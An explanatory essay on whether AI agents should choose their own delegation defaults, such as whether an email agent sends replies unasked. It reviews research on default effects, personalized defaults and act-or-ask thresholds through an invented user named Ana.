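# Personalized defaults that AI systems set for their own role

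## Defaults and delegation to an AI agent

A self-set default is a starting setting that an AI system chooses for its own role. For an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a person instead of only answering questions, this setting determines how much the agent may do before it has to ask. Today the company that makes the agent usually picks the default, and the user can change it afterwards. An agent that can predict how much a particular person would like to delegate could pick the default itself. The same system would then both estimate how much the person wants to delegate and do the delegated work. How much this matters depends on how likely people are to keep a default and on what they give up by leaving an agent's setting unchanged.

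A default is the setting that applies if a person does nothing. In the textbook case, organ donation, some countries register only people who opt in, while others count everyone who has not opted out as a donor. The review *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) opens with this contrast. The share of registered donors reaches the high nineties in percent in opt-out countries and stays far below that in opt-in countries. These countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the default. Research on retirement savings comes closer to doing so. Employees were 50% more likely to take part in a savings plan when the employer enrolled them automatically and let them withdraw than when they had to sign up.

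### Why people keep the setting they find

The most obvious reason people keep defaults is that changing them takes effort. A person has to notice the setting, find the menu and compare the alternatives, and someone in a hurry may check only whether the current setting will do. Chile once kept its organ donor default the same but made opting out harder by requiring a notarized statement instead of a ticked box.

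People also tend to treat a default as advice, because they suppose that whoever chose it had a reason and meant well. This depends on trust. In one study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, defaults had less effect on people who suspected that whoever set them had different intentions from their own.

Less obviously, a default changes how the alternatives look. Psychologists use the term reference dependence for people's tendency to judge options as gains or losses from a reference point, here the setting already in place, with a loss weighing more than an equal gain. *Partitioning default effects* (Dinner, Johnson, Goldstein and Liu, 2011) reports three experiments that produced default effects, and finds that reference dependence can play a major part in them. It proposes that a default influences the questions people ask themselves, and that the answers then shape their preference.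 On this account, someone whose software already sends email for her will think first of the time she would lose by approving each message, while someone whose software asks for approval will think first of the mistakes she would no longer catch. If that is right, the default helps some people form a preference rather than distorting one they already had.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each compared people who had to refuse a pre-selected option with people who had to ask for it. Pre-selection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons where people chose yes or no, it raised uptake by an average of about 27 percentage points, enough to take it from 40% to 67%, for example. The effect is large for this kind of research. A comparable analysis of how wording affects risky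 choices found an effect of 0.31 standard deviations.

The effects also varied widely. Forty-six comparisons found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and two found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond sampling error, was 98%. The confidence interval implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6. If they are normally distributed, about one new default in three would have an effect below 0.1 or above 1.3. The average therefore does not show how strong a particular default will be in a particular product.

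Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to find out which cause drives the differences in effect size. They trained two raters to judge how strongly each study's design involved effort, implied advice and a sense of the status quo. Defaults that looked like recommendations or like the status quo had larger effects. Effort made no detectable difference, but the team urges caution about that result because the ratings were rough and hardly any of the studies varied how hard it was to leave the default, which differs a great deal across real menus. Defaults also had markedly stronger effects on choices about products and services than on other choices, which is a reason to take them seriously in consumer software.

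Researchers disagree about how much publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, inflates such numbers. The check in the 2019 analysis suggested that the missing studies had even larger effects. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed a different and broader collection of studies, covering all kinds of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. It found no evidence of an effect after correcting for the bias, but that result is for all nudges together, and defaults are only one kind. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) estimated the effect of defaults alone at 0.58, but from just 14 observations and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably do influence people's choices, but the size of the effect is not known precisely.

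Time pressure seems to account for part of a default's advantage. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, that advantage grew when people decided quickly and became trivial or vanished when they took longer. Most people don't spend long on a new app's setup screen, so defaults may have more influence there.

The 2019 analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded comparisons with active choice, in which a person must choose and no default is set beforehand. The 27 points it reports are therefore the difference between two opposite defaults, and they do not show which default is closer to what people would have chosen without one. The search for studies also ended in May 2017, well before people had to decide how much an AI agent may do on their behalf.

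### What an agent's setting controls

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent takes actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe agents as software that contains one or more AI models and acts in some environment, for example by clicking a button on a website for the user. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its design lets it work without the user, and argue that developers can choose this separately from capability. For example, a developer can make a very capable agent stop before every step, or let a much weaker one run unattended if its task is simple and narrow.

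The usual device for stopping is the permission prompt, a question that the agent puts to the person before it acts. A delegation level determines when the prompt appears: it sets how much the agent may do without asking, for a given kind of task. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page for the company's programming agent Claude Code, describes such levels in a commercial product. In Manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. People who choose nothing start in auto mode on some subscription plans and in Manual mode on others, so a default determines which questions they ever see. (The settings file still calls Manual mode "default", which on several plans it no longer is.)

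People answering permission prompts have several concerns about an agent's action. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about an action's scope and risk, whether they could undo it, whether they could work out afterwards what had happened, and whether it matched what they wanted. Permissions alone don't ensure that match, because an agent can stay within them and still do something its user never asked for.

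A delegation level covers several things a person can hand over: doing the work, directing it (deciding what to take up, in what order and how), and the final say over whether the result takes effect. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 289 American adults about imagined uses of agents, calls these execution, leadership and authority, and adds collaboration, meaning how far the person stays involved along the way. A person can delegate more of one than of another. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", which hands over the doing and much of the directing but keeps the final say.

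When delegating to an AI agent, people seem to mind losing the final say most. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students gave a general-purpose agent wide latitude on advice and low-stakes work but demanded confirmation for actions that were irreversible and visible to others. They regretted unauthorized actions more than incorrect output.

People who keep the formal right to make a decision may still lose control over it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that support managers' decisions. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still formally approve the decisions.

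### Ana's email agent

Ana, an invented user, connects an AI agent to her email account. The agent reads incoming mail, writes replies and offers three settings for sending them. Under "draft only", it leaves each reply in her drafts folder for her to send. Under "ask before sending", it shows her a permission prompt and sends the reply if she approves. Under "send unasked", it sends the reply, and she finds out if she checks her sent folder.

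The agent writes the replies under all three settings, but the settings differ in who has the final say. If Ana does nothing, no replies go out under "draft only" or "ask before sending", and all of them go out under "send unasked". It is less clear who directs the work. Under any of the settings, the agent may already be choosing which emails to answer and what position to take, so Ana can approve every reply and still leave much of the real authority to the agent. Feng and colleagues classify agents by the user's remaining role. In their terms, "ask before sending" makes Ana an approver, and "send unasked" brings her close to an observer, although their observer has only an emergency off-switch and Ana can still change the setting.

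One such product is Anthropic's assistant Claude, which gained the ability to send and reply from Gmail in August 2026, as BGR's *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* reported. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude reads mail without asking but by default asks before it sends, replies or forwards. To change this, a user has to open the connectors menu from the chat window, pick Gmail and adjust the permissions, which is easy but the sort of task people put off. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, warns against letting the assistant send without approval. The errors can be small, as when one person reported that Claude had signed off emails with "cheers", a word that person had never used. Ana would delete the word if Claude asked before sending, but if it sent unasked, the recipient would read it before she did.

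One experiment suggests that more prompts would not necessarily give Ana more control. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 participants each had an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat. For some, the agent asked before sending every message. For others, it sent everything without asking, and they could only watch. For the rest, it sent messages by default but asked first when a separate model detected sensitive content. This last group worried less about privacy, trusted the agent more and felt more in control than people who approved every message, and they were better at spotting leaks of private information. Trust, privacy concern and willingness to use the agent did not differ significantly between people whose agent always asked and people whose agent never asked. Each participant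 spent only about 15 minutes on the study, and the other people in the chat were largely scripted, so the results describe first impressions. Asking Ana only at the right moments may still help her more than asking every time, but a person or system would have to judge which moments those are.

The maker can choose one starting setting for all its customers, including Ana. In *Deciding by Default*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein lists what can go wrong with this approach. The people who choose defaults may know too little or serve their own interests, or customers may differ too much for one setting to suit them all. An alternative is active choice, where Ana would have to pick one of the three settings at setup and the agent would send nothing until she did. Sunstein weighs the burden of deciding against the harm from errors, and notes that people who had to decide everything would soon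 be overwhelmed. Ana also doesn't know on her first day how well the agent writes. A default fitted to her personally would suit her without requiring her to decide, and Sunstein favours such defaults, at least where people can trust whoever sets them.

An email agent is probably best placed to personalize its own defaults, since it has access to Ana's mail and could learn from the drafts she rewrites. Suppose it predicts that she would like "send unasked" and starts her there. The usual reasons people keep defaults now favour the agent's own guess: she must find the menu to change it, she may take it as advice from a system that knows her correspondence, and going back to approving each message will feel like losing the time she has saved. She may keep the setting because the prediction was right or because it was the default, and the agent has the same authority either way. It is an open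 question whether anyone, including the agent, can tell these cases apart and, if not, whether the agent should choose the default.

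## Defaults fitted to each person

Well before AI agents could send email, lawyers, economists and marketing researchers were arguing about how closely a default should fit the person who gets it. Much of that argument is about what the setter of a default has to know and whether people can trust it, so it applies fairly directly to Ana's agent.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of errors

Sunstein considers the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. Both differ among a single default for everyone, active choice, and personalized defaults, which the setter picks by predicting what each person would want.

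A single default takes almost no effort, since only the people who opt out have to think, but it produces many errors if people want different things. Active choice makes everybody decide, and it reduces errors only if people know enough to choose well. When information is hard to get, active choice can increase both the effort people spend deciding and the errors they make. Sunstein made this point at a seminar covered in The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*.

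In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, a draft lecture, Sunstein (2012) gives rules of thumb for choosing among the three. He prefers a single default to active choice when the subject is confusing and unfamiliar, people would rather not choose, and they don't differ in ways that matter. He prefers active choice when the subject is familiar, people like choosing and differ from one another, and whoever would set the default lacks information. Where people differ, he prefers a personalized default to a single one. He also prefers an accurate personalized default to active choice if its setter is trustworthy and people can opt out.

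An email agent falls between the first two rules, because people differ in what they want it to send but new users are unfamiliar with it. A personalized default looks most attractive in such a case, so it matters a lot whether the setter is informed, capable and trustworthy, the three conditions Sunstein listed at the seminar. If people don't trust the setter or have private information it lacks, he would rather ask them.

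Sunstein compares personalized defaults to the way families and friends pick a restaurant for someone, assuming she will like what she liked before and leaving her free to object. The comparison is persuasive because a spouse usually knows a lot about the other person and also wants her to enjoy the meal. A company with access to years of someone's mail may know as much about her without wanting its defaults to benefit her.

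He also became a little more cautious. In the 2012 draft, he wrote that personalized defaults from trustworthy setters offered "almost all" of the advantages of active choice. In the abstract of the published article, *Deciding by Default*, he changed this to "most (not all)". One missing advantage, which he had already mentioned in a footnote to the draft, is that people learn by choosing for themselves.

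### Fitting a default with data

In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), the legal scholars Porat and Strahilevitz work out how a legal system might produce personalized defaults. They begin with people who die without a will, whose property the law divides by a default rule. Research they cite found that 55% of married fathers but only 34% of married mothers left everything to their spouse, so a rule that ignores sex will fit one group worse than the other. A crude personalized default would use one visible characteristic, such as sex, while a granular one would combine many characteristics with records of the person's behavior, such as their purchases.

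To learn what different kinds of people want, Porat and Strahilevitz propose paying a sample of one million Americans to choose contract terms actively, with plenty of information and time. A government agency or an industry group would then look for patterns in those choices. Everyone else, about 314 million people at the time, would get by default the terms chosen by the sample members most like them. People could see the profile behind their defaults and ask for changes to it. Porat and Strahilevitz would have firms or regulators set the terms before a sale, so that customers could read them. They are warier of courts working out afterwards what someone would have wanted.

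In this scheme, the defaults come from the choices of people who had no default to influence them. If a company instead learned its defaults from users it had already given a default, their choices would partly reflect the company's own earlier choice.

The scheme also depends on how well observable facts predict a particular wish, and the evidence Porat and Strahilevitz present is mixed. One model they describe used people's Facebook activity to predict 33% of the variation in extraversion, 26% in neuroticism and 17% in conscientiousness. But personality may not predict what someone wants on a specific question. Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler surveyed about 340 people online and found no significant relationship between the five standard personality traits and being an organ donor. Social conservatism did predict it, but explained only 9% of the variation. Porat and Strahilevitz, who favour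 personalization, thought this was probably too weak to justify giving people different defaults on such a question.

Marketing researchers developed a similar idea under the name "smart defaults". *Smart Defaults* (Smith, Goldstein and Johnson, 2009) uses airbags as an example. Standard airbags saved lives overall but endangered children and small women. Newer airbags inflate or stay off depending on the weight of the person in the seat. For retirement savings, the paper suggests a simple formula that uses a new employee's age, family status and planned retirement age.

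*Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices* (Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes several kinds of personalized default by the information behind them. A smart default uses what the company knows about a customer or customer group. For example, an email agent might start lawyers on "draft only". A persistent default repeats the customer's past choices, as when an airline gives an aisle seat to someone who has picked one before. An adaptive default changes with the choices a customer is making now. If a user sent five drafts in a row without editing them, an adaptive agent might offer to send the sixth itself.

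These methods trade speed against accuracy. Smith and colleagues note that a company has to gather enough information, quickly enough, to do better than a single default. They also say that smart defaults rely on the firm understanding customers better than customers understand themselves at the start of a decision. For an email agent, this assumption is only partly plausible. The company probably knows better than Ana how often its agent makes mistakes, but Ana knows better how much a mistake in a message to her landlord or her sister would harm her.

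### Objections and replies

One objection is that defaults fitted to past choices keep people choosing the same things. Sunstein accepts this for areas such as music, food and news, where people gain from trying new things. In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's later book on the subject, the law scholar Doerfler thinks Sunstein concedes the point too quickly. A film service could build variety into its picks, such as by making 2% of them contemporary Scandinavian films. And people who choose for themselves from thousands of films often fall back on what they already know, so active choice may not broaden their tastes.

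Doerfler's reply works better for films than for delegation levels. An unfamiliar film wastes an evening at most, whereas an agent that sent a few emails without being asked, just for variety, could do real damage. Reverting defaults, which Goldstein and colleagues describe, are a safer way to keep a setting from becoming permanent because they return to the standard setting after some time. Reverting may annoy some customers, they concede, but it can also get people to look at alternatives they would otherwise have missed.

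People may also lose the ability to choose well if they rarely do it. Doerfler's example of satellite navigation shows why this is hard to avoid. A suggested route saves effort only if the driver more or less accepts it without working out the alternatives. Likewise, if Ana checks whether the predicted setting is right for her, she spends the effort that the prediction was supposed to save. Sunstein would have people make some decisions themselves for a related reason. He thinks voters, for example, ought to think and take part, even if a computer could predict their votes. Doerfler answers that many voters pay little attention as it is, and that a default should be compared with how people really choose.

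That is a fair point about a setup screen, where a new user has little to go on and probably clicks through, but it is less convincing about the weeks that follow. Someone who starts on "draft only" reads what the agent writes and learns where it goes wrong, so she is better placed to choose later than someone who starts on "send unasked" and may see hardly any of its work.

Accurate personalization also needs a lot of personal data. Sunstein suggested at the Pennsylvania seminar that privacy settings could remain an active choice, even if other settings had defaults. Porat and Strahilevitz point out that companies already collect this information to increase their profits, and that their own proposal would add little to what is collected. *Personalized Privacy*, Birnhack's (2020) response to their article, starts from the principle that individuals have the power and the legal right to determine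 what happens to data about them. On that principle, a company that already has the data is not automatically free to use them as it likes. An email agent must read Ana's mail to answer it, but by allowing this she has not obviously agreed to let it study her mail for signs of how much control she would give up.

The most serious objection is probably that whoever sets the default may be serving its own interests. Goldstein and colleagues report that a large European railway began adding seat reservations to online tickets unless customers unticked a box. The share of tickets with a reservation rose from 9% to 47%, which brought in an extra $40 million a year. That default was the same for everyone, so a journalist or a rival could have found it by buying one ticket. But Porat and Strahilevitz concede that a merchant who knows that a particular customer dislikes risk could overcharge her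 for protection, and that this is much harder to spot when everybody gets different terms.

Doerfler reports two reassurances from Sunstein, that competitors can win customers by offering better defaults and that people will reject a default that is bad enough. Both seem weaker when defaults are personal, because customers can't easily compare what two companies would offer them, and people have to notice that a setting is bad before they can reject it. Smith and colleagues argue that firms can profit in the long run from the loyalty of satisfied customers, but they acknowledge that a firm's interests and its customers' interests may diverge. They ask whether a smart default that doesn't fit is the fault of the company, for its poor method, or of the customer, for accepting the result. They think companies cannot simply blame customers for mistakes that arise from the companies' defaults.

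### An example with assumed costs

The following invented example combines these considerations. Suppose 100 people get an email agent. Sixty want it only to write drafts, and 40 want it to send emails without asking. Anyone who has to choose a setting loses 3 units for the trouble. Someone who wants the agent to send emails without asking but gets only drafts loses 10 units, for the messages it could have sent. Someone who wants only drafts but gets an agent that sends without asking loses 30 units, because a bad email is harder to put right than a late one. Assume for now that nobody changes a default, and that people who make an active choice choose correctly.

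| Arrangement | People with the wrong setting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Drafts only" for everyone | 40 | 40 × 10 = 400 |
| "Send unasked" for everyone | 60 | 60 × 30 = 1,800 |
| Active choice | 0 | 100 × 3 = 300 |
| Predictor right for 85 people, all errors toward drafting | 15 | 15 × 10 = 150 |
| Predictor right for 85 people, all errors toward sending | 15 | 15 × 30 = 450 |

The two predictors in the table are equally accurate, but one has half the total of active choice and the other has a higher total than giving everyone drafts. Replacing an error toward drafting with one toward sending adds 20, so with *k* errors toward sending the total is 150 + 20*k*. The predictor beats active choice if at most 7 of its 15 errors are toward sending, and it beats giving everyone drafts if at most 12 are. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether personalization helps. A predictor that is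 right for only 75 people, with all 25 errors toward drafting, has a total of 250, compared with 450 for the more accurate one that errs toward sending. A company that wanted people to use its agent more could shift its predictor's errors toward sending and still truthfully advertise 85% accuracy.

Product designers already consider which errors are worse when they set defaults. One brand of child car seat has two sets of holes for the straps, a lower one for newborns and a higher one for older children. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the company sells the seat with the straps in the lower holes because most buyers have newborns and straps that are too loose are more dangerous than straps that are too tight. Parents are also more likely to notice and adjust tight straps than loose ones. Porat and Strahilevitz make a similar point about law, where society may prefer that some people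 pay for a warranty they don't want rather than that others lose one they badly need.

The same figures can be used to choose a default for one person from a prediction about her. Let *p* be the probability that she wants unasked sending. Starting her on drafts has an expected loss of 10*p*, and starting her on sending has an expected loss of 30(1 − *p*). Sending has the lower expected loss only when *p* is above 0.75, so someone who is 70% likely to want unasked sending should still start on drafts. If the system can also ask her, with a loss of 3, then drafts are best when *p* is below 0.3, sending is best when *p* is above 0.9, and asking is best in between.

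Asking only the people whose predictions are uncertain can have a lower total cost than requiring active choice from everyone or setting a default for everyone. Suppose the system asks the 30 people for whom the 85% predictor is least confident, at a cost of 90. If all 15 of the predictor's errors were among them, the total is 90. If only 10 were, the remaining 5 errors bring the total to between 140 and 240, depending on their direction, still below the 300 for active choice. This only works if the predictor's confidence is a good guide to when it might be wrong.

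The assumption that nobody changes a default is too strong, but some unsuitable defaults are easier to notice than others. People with unwanted drafts see them piling up every day, while people whose agent sends unasked may not discover a bad message until someone complains, so they would be slower to change the setting. If half of the 40 people who want unasked sending changed the setting themselves, at a cost of 3 each, "drafts only" for everyone would have a total cost of 260 and would beat active choice. Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) have a way to estimate such movements for retirement savings, which starts by observing what some people choose when there is no default. They then calculate how many people each possible default would pull away from those choices, and how far, under different assumptions about the strength of the pull.

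The total under active choice may also exceed 300, since new users can choose badly. If ten of the people who would be better off with an AI that sends without asking chose drafts instead, the total would rise to 400, the same as giving everyone drafts.

Errors also harm some people more than others, which the single figure of 30 doesn't reflect. Sunstein asked people whether they would want a system that automatically bought household goods when they ran out. Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly said yes, but a nationally representative sample was far less keen. Doerfler suspects that the students were richer and less afraid of an automatic charge at the wrong moment. A predictor could get both groups' general tastes right and still do harm by treating its errors as equally minor for everyone.

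Finally, the example assumes that each person has a fixed wish that the predictor gets right or wrong. An experiment Sunstein ran with about 150 law students suggests that wishes can be less settled than that. He asked them to imagine a job with a salary of $120,000. Students who started with two weeks of vacation would give up a median of $6,000 in salary for two more weeks. Students who already had the extra two weeks by default wanted a median of $13,000 to give them up. If someone had asked these students how much they valued vacation, their answers would have depended on the default.

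A predictor therefore needs a rule for which answer counts as the person's wish. Smith and colleagues suggest using what people choose when they have to choose and there is no default, but they acknowledge that this can conflict with what people say they want. Most Americans told pollsters that they approved of organ donation, yet only a minority agreed to become donors when an office such as a motor vehicle agency made them choose. Porat and Strahilevitz would use the choices people make with information and time, and they accept that these may differ from the same people's snap judgments. Ana's choice on the first day, before she has read any of the agent's replies, may be quite different from her choice after a month of correcting them, and a predictor can get one right without getting the other right.

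## How a system predicts what a person wants to delegate

Before Ana's agent sends a reply without asking her, it has to estimate how likely she is to want it sent, and it needs a rule for when that likelihood is high enough. Researchers have had a workable rule for decades. The estimate is harder, and one detailed attempt, on permissions to share personal data with AI agents, gets about one decision in seven wrong.

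### When to act and when to ask

Software adapted to its users' habits long before today's AI agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes early agents by the computer scientist Pattie Maes, which learned a user's habits from observation and feedback and then took the initiative on routine tasks. These agents soon led to the question of how much initiative an assistant should take, which Horvitz treated as a calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked on top of the Outlook email program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar with a guess at the appointment for her to correct.

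Under Horvitz's rule, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that Ana wants a particular reply sent as the agent has written it. With the invented penalties from the earlier example (3 units for a question, 30 for an unwanted message, 10 for a wanted reply left in her drafts), the agent asks her when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.9 and sends the reply without asking when *p* is above 0.9. These thresholds are the same as in her starting setting, but the agent now applies them to every message.

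The upper threshold follows from a general rule. If a question costs *c* and an unwanted action does harm *h*, acting unasked beats asking when (1 − *p*) × *h* is less than *c*, which means that *p* must exceed 1 − *c*/*h*. (Horvitz also let the value of a question depend on whether the user wants the action, which moves the thresholds but leaves the method as it is.)

The threshold for sending a reply depends heavily on how much harm a bad one would do. If the harm would be 6 units, the agent should send the reply when its probability of being right is above 0.5, but if the harm would be 300, the agent needs 0.99. When the harm is less than 3, a question is never worth asking. So a predictor that is 95% sure may be good enough to confirm a dentist's appointment but not nearly good enough to give notice on Ana's apartment. If the burden of a question rises to 7.5 units, the two thresholds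 meet at 0.75. Above that burden, the agent should never ask and should choose between sending and leaving the draft.

A wrong guess by LookOut did little harm, since it only put an unwanted calendar on the screen. Horvitz pointed out that this annoys people more when they are concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should rise at those times. With email, the threshold can fall instead. If Ana is busy, a question disrupts her more but a bad message does the same harm, so under the rule the agent sends more messages without asking just when she is least likely to notice. LookOut also had a model of how long people look at a message before they are ready for an offer of help, and it could wait until then. Ana's agent could likewise save its questions until she next opens her inbox, if the replies can wait.

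Someone has to decide how bad each outcome is. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold implies a ratio, and a user who picks 0.9 is treating an unwanted action as ten times as bad as a question. An agent that set its own default would be choosing this ratio as well as estimating *p*. Ana couldn't tell whether her agent sent so much because it was sure of her wishes or because it treated mistakes as minor.

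The rule assumes that Ana answers a question correctly, so no harm remains once she has replied. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) states this assumption explicitly in a model of several agents that share one person's attention. If Ana approves a reply without reading it, the question has still taken some of her attention, and the reply may still harm her.

Wang and colleagues model the burden of a question in more detail than the simple rule does, with separate penalties for notifying the person, taking her time to answer, and delaying the task. If the agent finds the answer in old records while it waits, it can withdraw the question and save her the time of answering. The best time to ask therefore depends on more than the agent's uncertainty. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, and which question the person should answer first depends on all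 the others in the queue. In 864 simulated cases, the penalties under their policy were on average 18% to 31% lower than under three standard rules for when to ask.

Their agents lack facts, such as a delivery date, that they can find in the records. Old records can't supply permission in the same way. Ana's mail may show that she has always accepted her sister's invitations, but this is only evidence of what she would say if asked. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which also weighs benefits against the drawbacks of interruptions, questions and errors, argues that a lack of authorization can't be treated as just a penalty that enough benefit could outweigh. Otherwise an agent could sign a lease for Ana as soon as it was 99.9% sure she would like the apartment. This objection seems right for large commitments. The rule can still decide when to ask, but only within the range of actions the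 person has already allowed. If the agent sets its own default, it also chooses that range, which blurs the line between the person's decision and the agent's.

### Predicting permissions from past decisions

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate something close to *p*. Other researchers had already built predictors for phone apps, smart homes and voice assistants, including a 2016 "personalized privacy assistant" that recommended settings for phone permissions. Those systems dealt with a short list of known resources, such as a phone's location. An AI agent keeps encountering new kinds of data, and a conventional predictor needs retraining for each one.

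The team recruited 205 Americans online and discarded the responses of two. Participants imagined they were training a futuristic personal assistant. In 20 scenarios from areas such as travel, health and finance, the assistant requested data for a tool, for example a Social Security number for a tax program. Participants could answer "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share". In five scenarios the assistant also requested data it didn't need, and the team warned participants to look out for this.

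The predictor combines two methods. The first is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. The model, OpenAI's o3-mini, received a short description of the person (age range, education, gender, experience with AI, attitude to privacy) and a list of their past decisions, then predicted the next decision and gave a confidence score. The second is collaborative filtering, which is common in systems that recommend films or products. It finds people who have made similar decisions in the past and predicts that they will continue to do so. Collaborative filtering can't handle a kind of data that nobody has decided about yet, while the language model alone has only one person's history. The team therefore added the filter's most confident predictions to the language model's prompt.

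The combined predictor correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. The language model alone reached 84.4% and the filter alone 83.3%, so combining them helped only slightly. Participants had granted 5,244 of the requests, so a program that granted everything would have scored 69%.

The predictor made the two kinds of error at similar rates, granting 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and refusing 14.8% of those they had granted. Because people granted far more requests than they refused, this comes to about 350 wrong grants and 780 wrong refusals. About 7% of the requests that the predictor granted were ones the person had refused.

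The predictor's accuracy depended heavily on how much it knew about a person. Without any past decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than the program that grants everything, but it was safer because it caught about 70% of the requests that people refused. Wu and colleagues then gave it the person's decisions in more and more scenarios. The table below combines the error rates they report with the costs from Ana's example, which are 30 for a wrong grant and 10 for a wrong refusal. Asking about all 100 requests, at 3 each, would cost 300.

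| Past scenarios the predictor had seen | Refused requests it granted | Granted requests it refused | Cost per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 34.3% | 519 |
| 1 to 4 | 25.4% | 20.9% | 379 |
| 2 to 8 | 21.2% | 16.4% | 309 |
| 3 to 12 | 18.7% | 15.3% | 278 |
| 4 to 16 | 15.2% | 14.8% | 242 |

With these weights, a system that knows only a person's profile does much worse than one that asks every time, and automatic decisions do better than asking only after the person has answered questions about several scenarios. This is a reason not to set Ana's delegation level on her first day from her age and general attitude to AI. The exact number of scenarios needed means little, because the weights are invented and a passport number in the wrong hands could do far more than 30 units of harm. The predictor could also do better on this measure. The team tuned the collaborative filter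 to make both error rates equal, but if wrong grants are three times as bad as wrong refusals, it should lean toward refusing.

The other way to cut errors is for the system to decide only the easy cases. When the team kept only predictions with a confidence score of at least 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4%, the first figure given in the paper's conclusion. Those predictions covered only 25.9% of the requests, leaving the person to decide the rest. At Ana's costs, the total is between 237 and 266 per 100 requests, depending on which kind of error the confident predictions make. That is modestly below the 300 for asking every time and similar to the 242 for letting the system decide every request, but with far fewer wrong grants than the latter. If a wrong grant cost 100 instead of 30, letting the system decide every request would cost about 570, much more than asking every time.

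Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on "always share" and "never share", which participants chose for about 45% of requests on average. More than half the time, they wanted the assistant to ask again. "Yes, but ask me next time" is the most informative answer for setting a delegation level, and this predictor cannot produce it. It can only report low confidence, which does not mean that the person wants to be asked. Ana might approve every reply to her landlord and still want to see each one first, but a predictor that learned from her approvals would become very confident that it could stop asking.

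The study has other limits. No participant's real data was sent anywhere, and each person spent about 18 minutes on the study, so it didn't test how the predictor handles someone whose preferences change over a month. The team also assumed the predictor was trustworthy, and proposed keeping it out of reach of the language model that does the work.

### Wishes that depend on the task

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed people about 45 imagined uses of an AI agent across nine areas of life, with each person rating one use from each area. On a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average rating was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

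People's answers varied widely around the averages. In personal finance, 17.0% wanted the AI to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing. A single default for finance would suit few of these people, so personalization could help. But the survey suggests that a general profile is a poor guide to what a person wants to delegate. After adjusting for other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted more automation of a task if they trusted the agent with it, had already used AI for it or expected it to save them money. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. General attitude to AI, knowledge of AI and frequency of use had no significant effect. These three factors may still matter by affecting trust, which the analysis also adjusted for, but the result is consistent with the permission predictor's weak performance when it had only a profile.

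Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. The evidence that this is common is mixed. When people who wanted at least some help from the AI described in their own words how it should do the task, only 8.8% of their answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto. That figure is probably too low, since the question didn't mention approval and many people may have taken it for granted. Two thirds of the answers asked the AI to assist or work alongside the person, about half asked it to carry out the task itself, and a quarter asked for both. The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI, and none of them had to use the agent they described.

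The act-or-ask rule counts a question only as a loss, so it misses people, perhaps only some, who want the final say for its own sake. Suppose Ana loses *v* units whenever the agent sends something without her approval, even a message she would have approved. Sending without asking then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × 30 + *v*. If *v* is 2, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.97. If *v* is 3 or more, asking is at least as good however certain the agent is. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* who regretted an agent's unauthorized actions more than its incorrect output seem to have a *v* well above zero. For such people, predicting *p* more accurately isn't enough, and the agent also has to learn *v*.

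A system can also use the action itself to predict whether a person wants to delegate it. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, built 48 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair were meant to differ in one of four features: whether the user had asked for the action, what was at stake, whether the action was reversible, or whether other people would see it. One pair contrasts moving a file to the trash with deleting it permanently. Ten AI models had to choose between acting, asking permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. All acted much less often when the user hadn't requested the action. Whether other people would see the result made little difference to the models, although the students in *Assistant or Actor?* cared about that.

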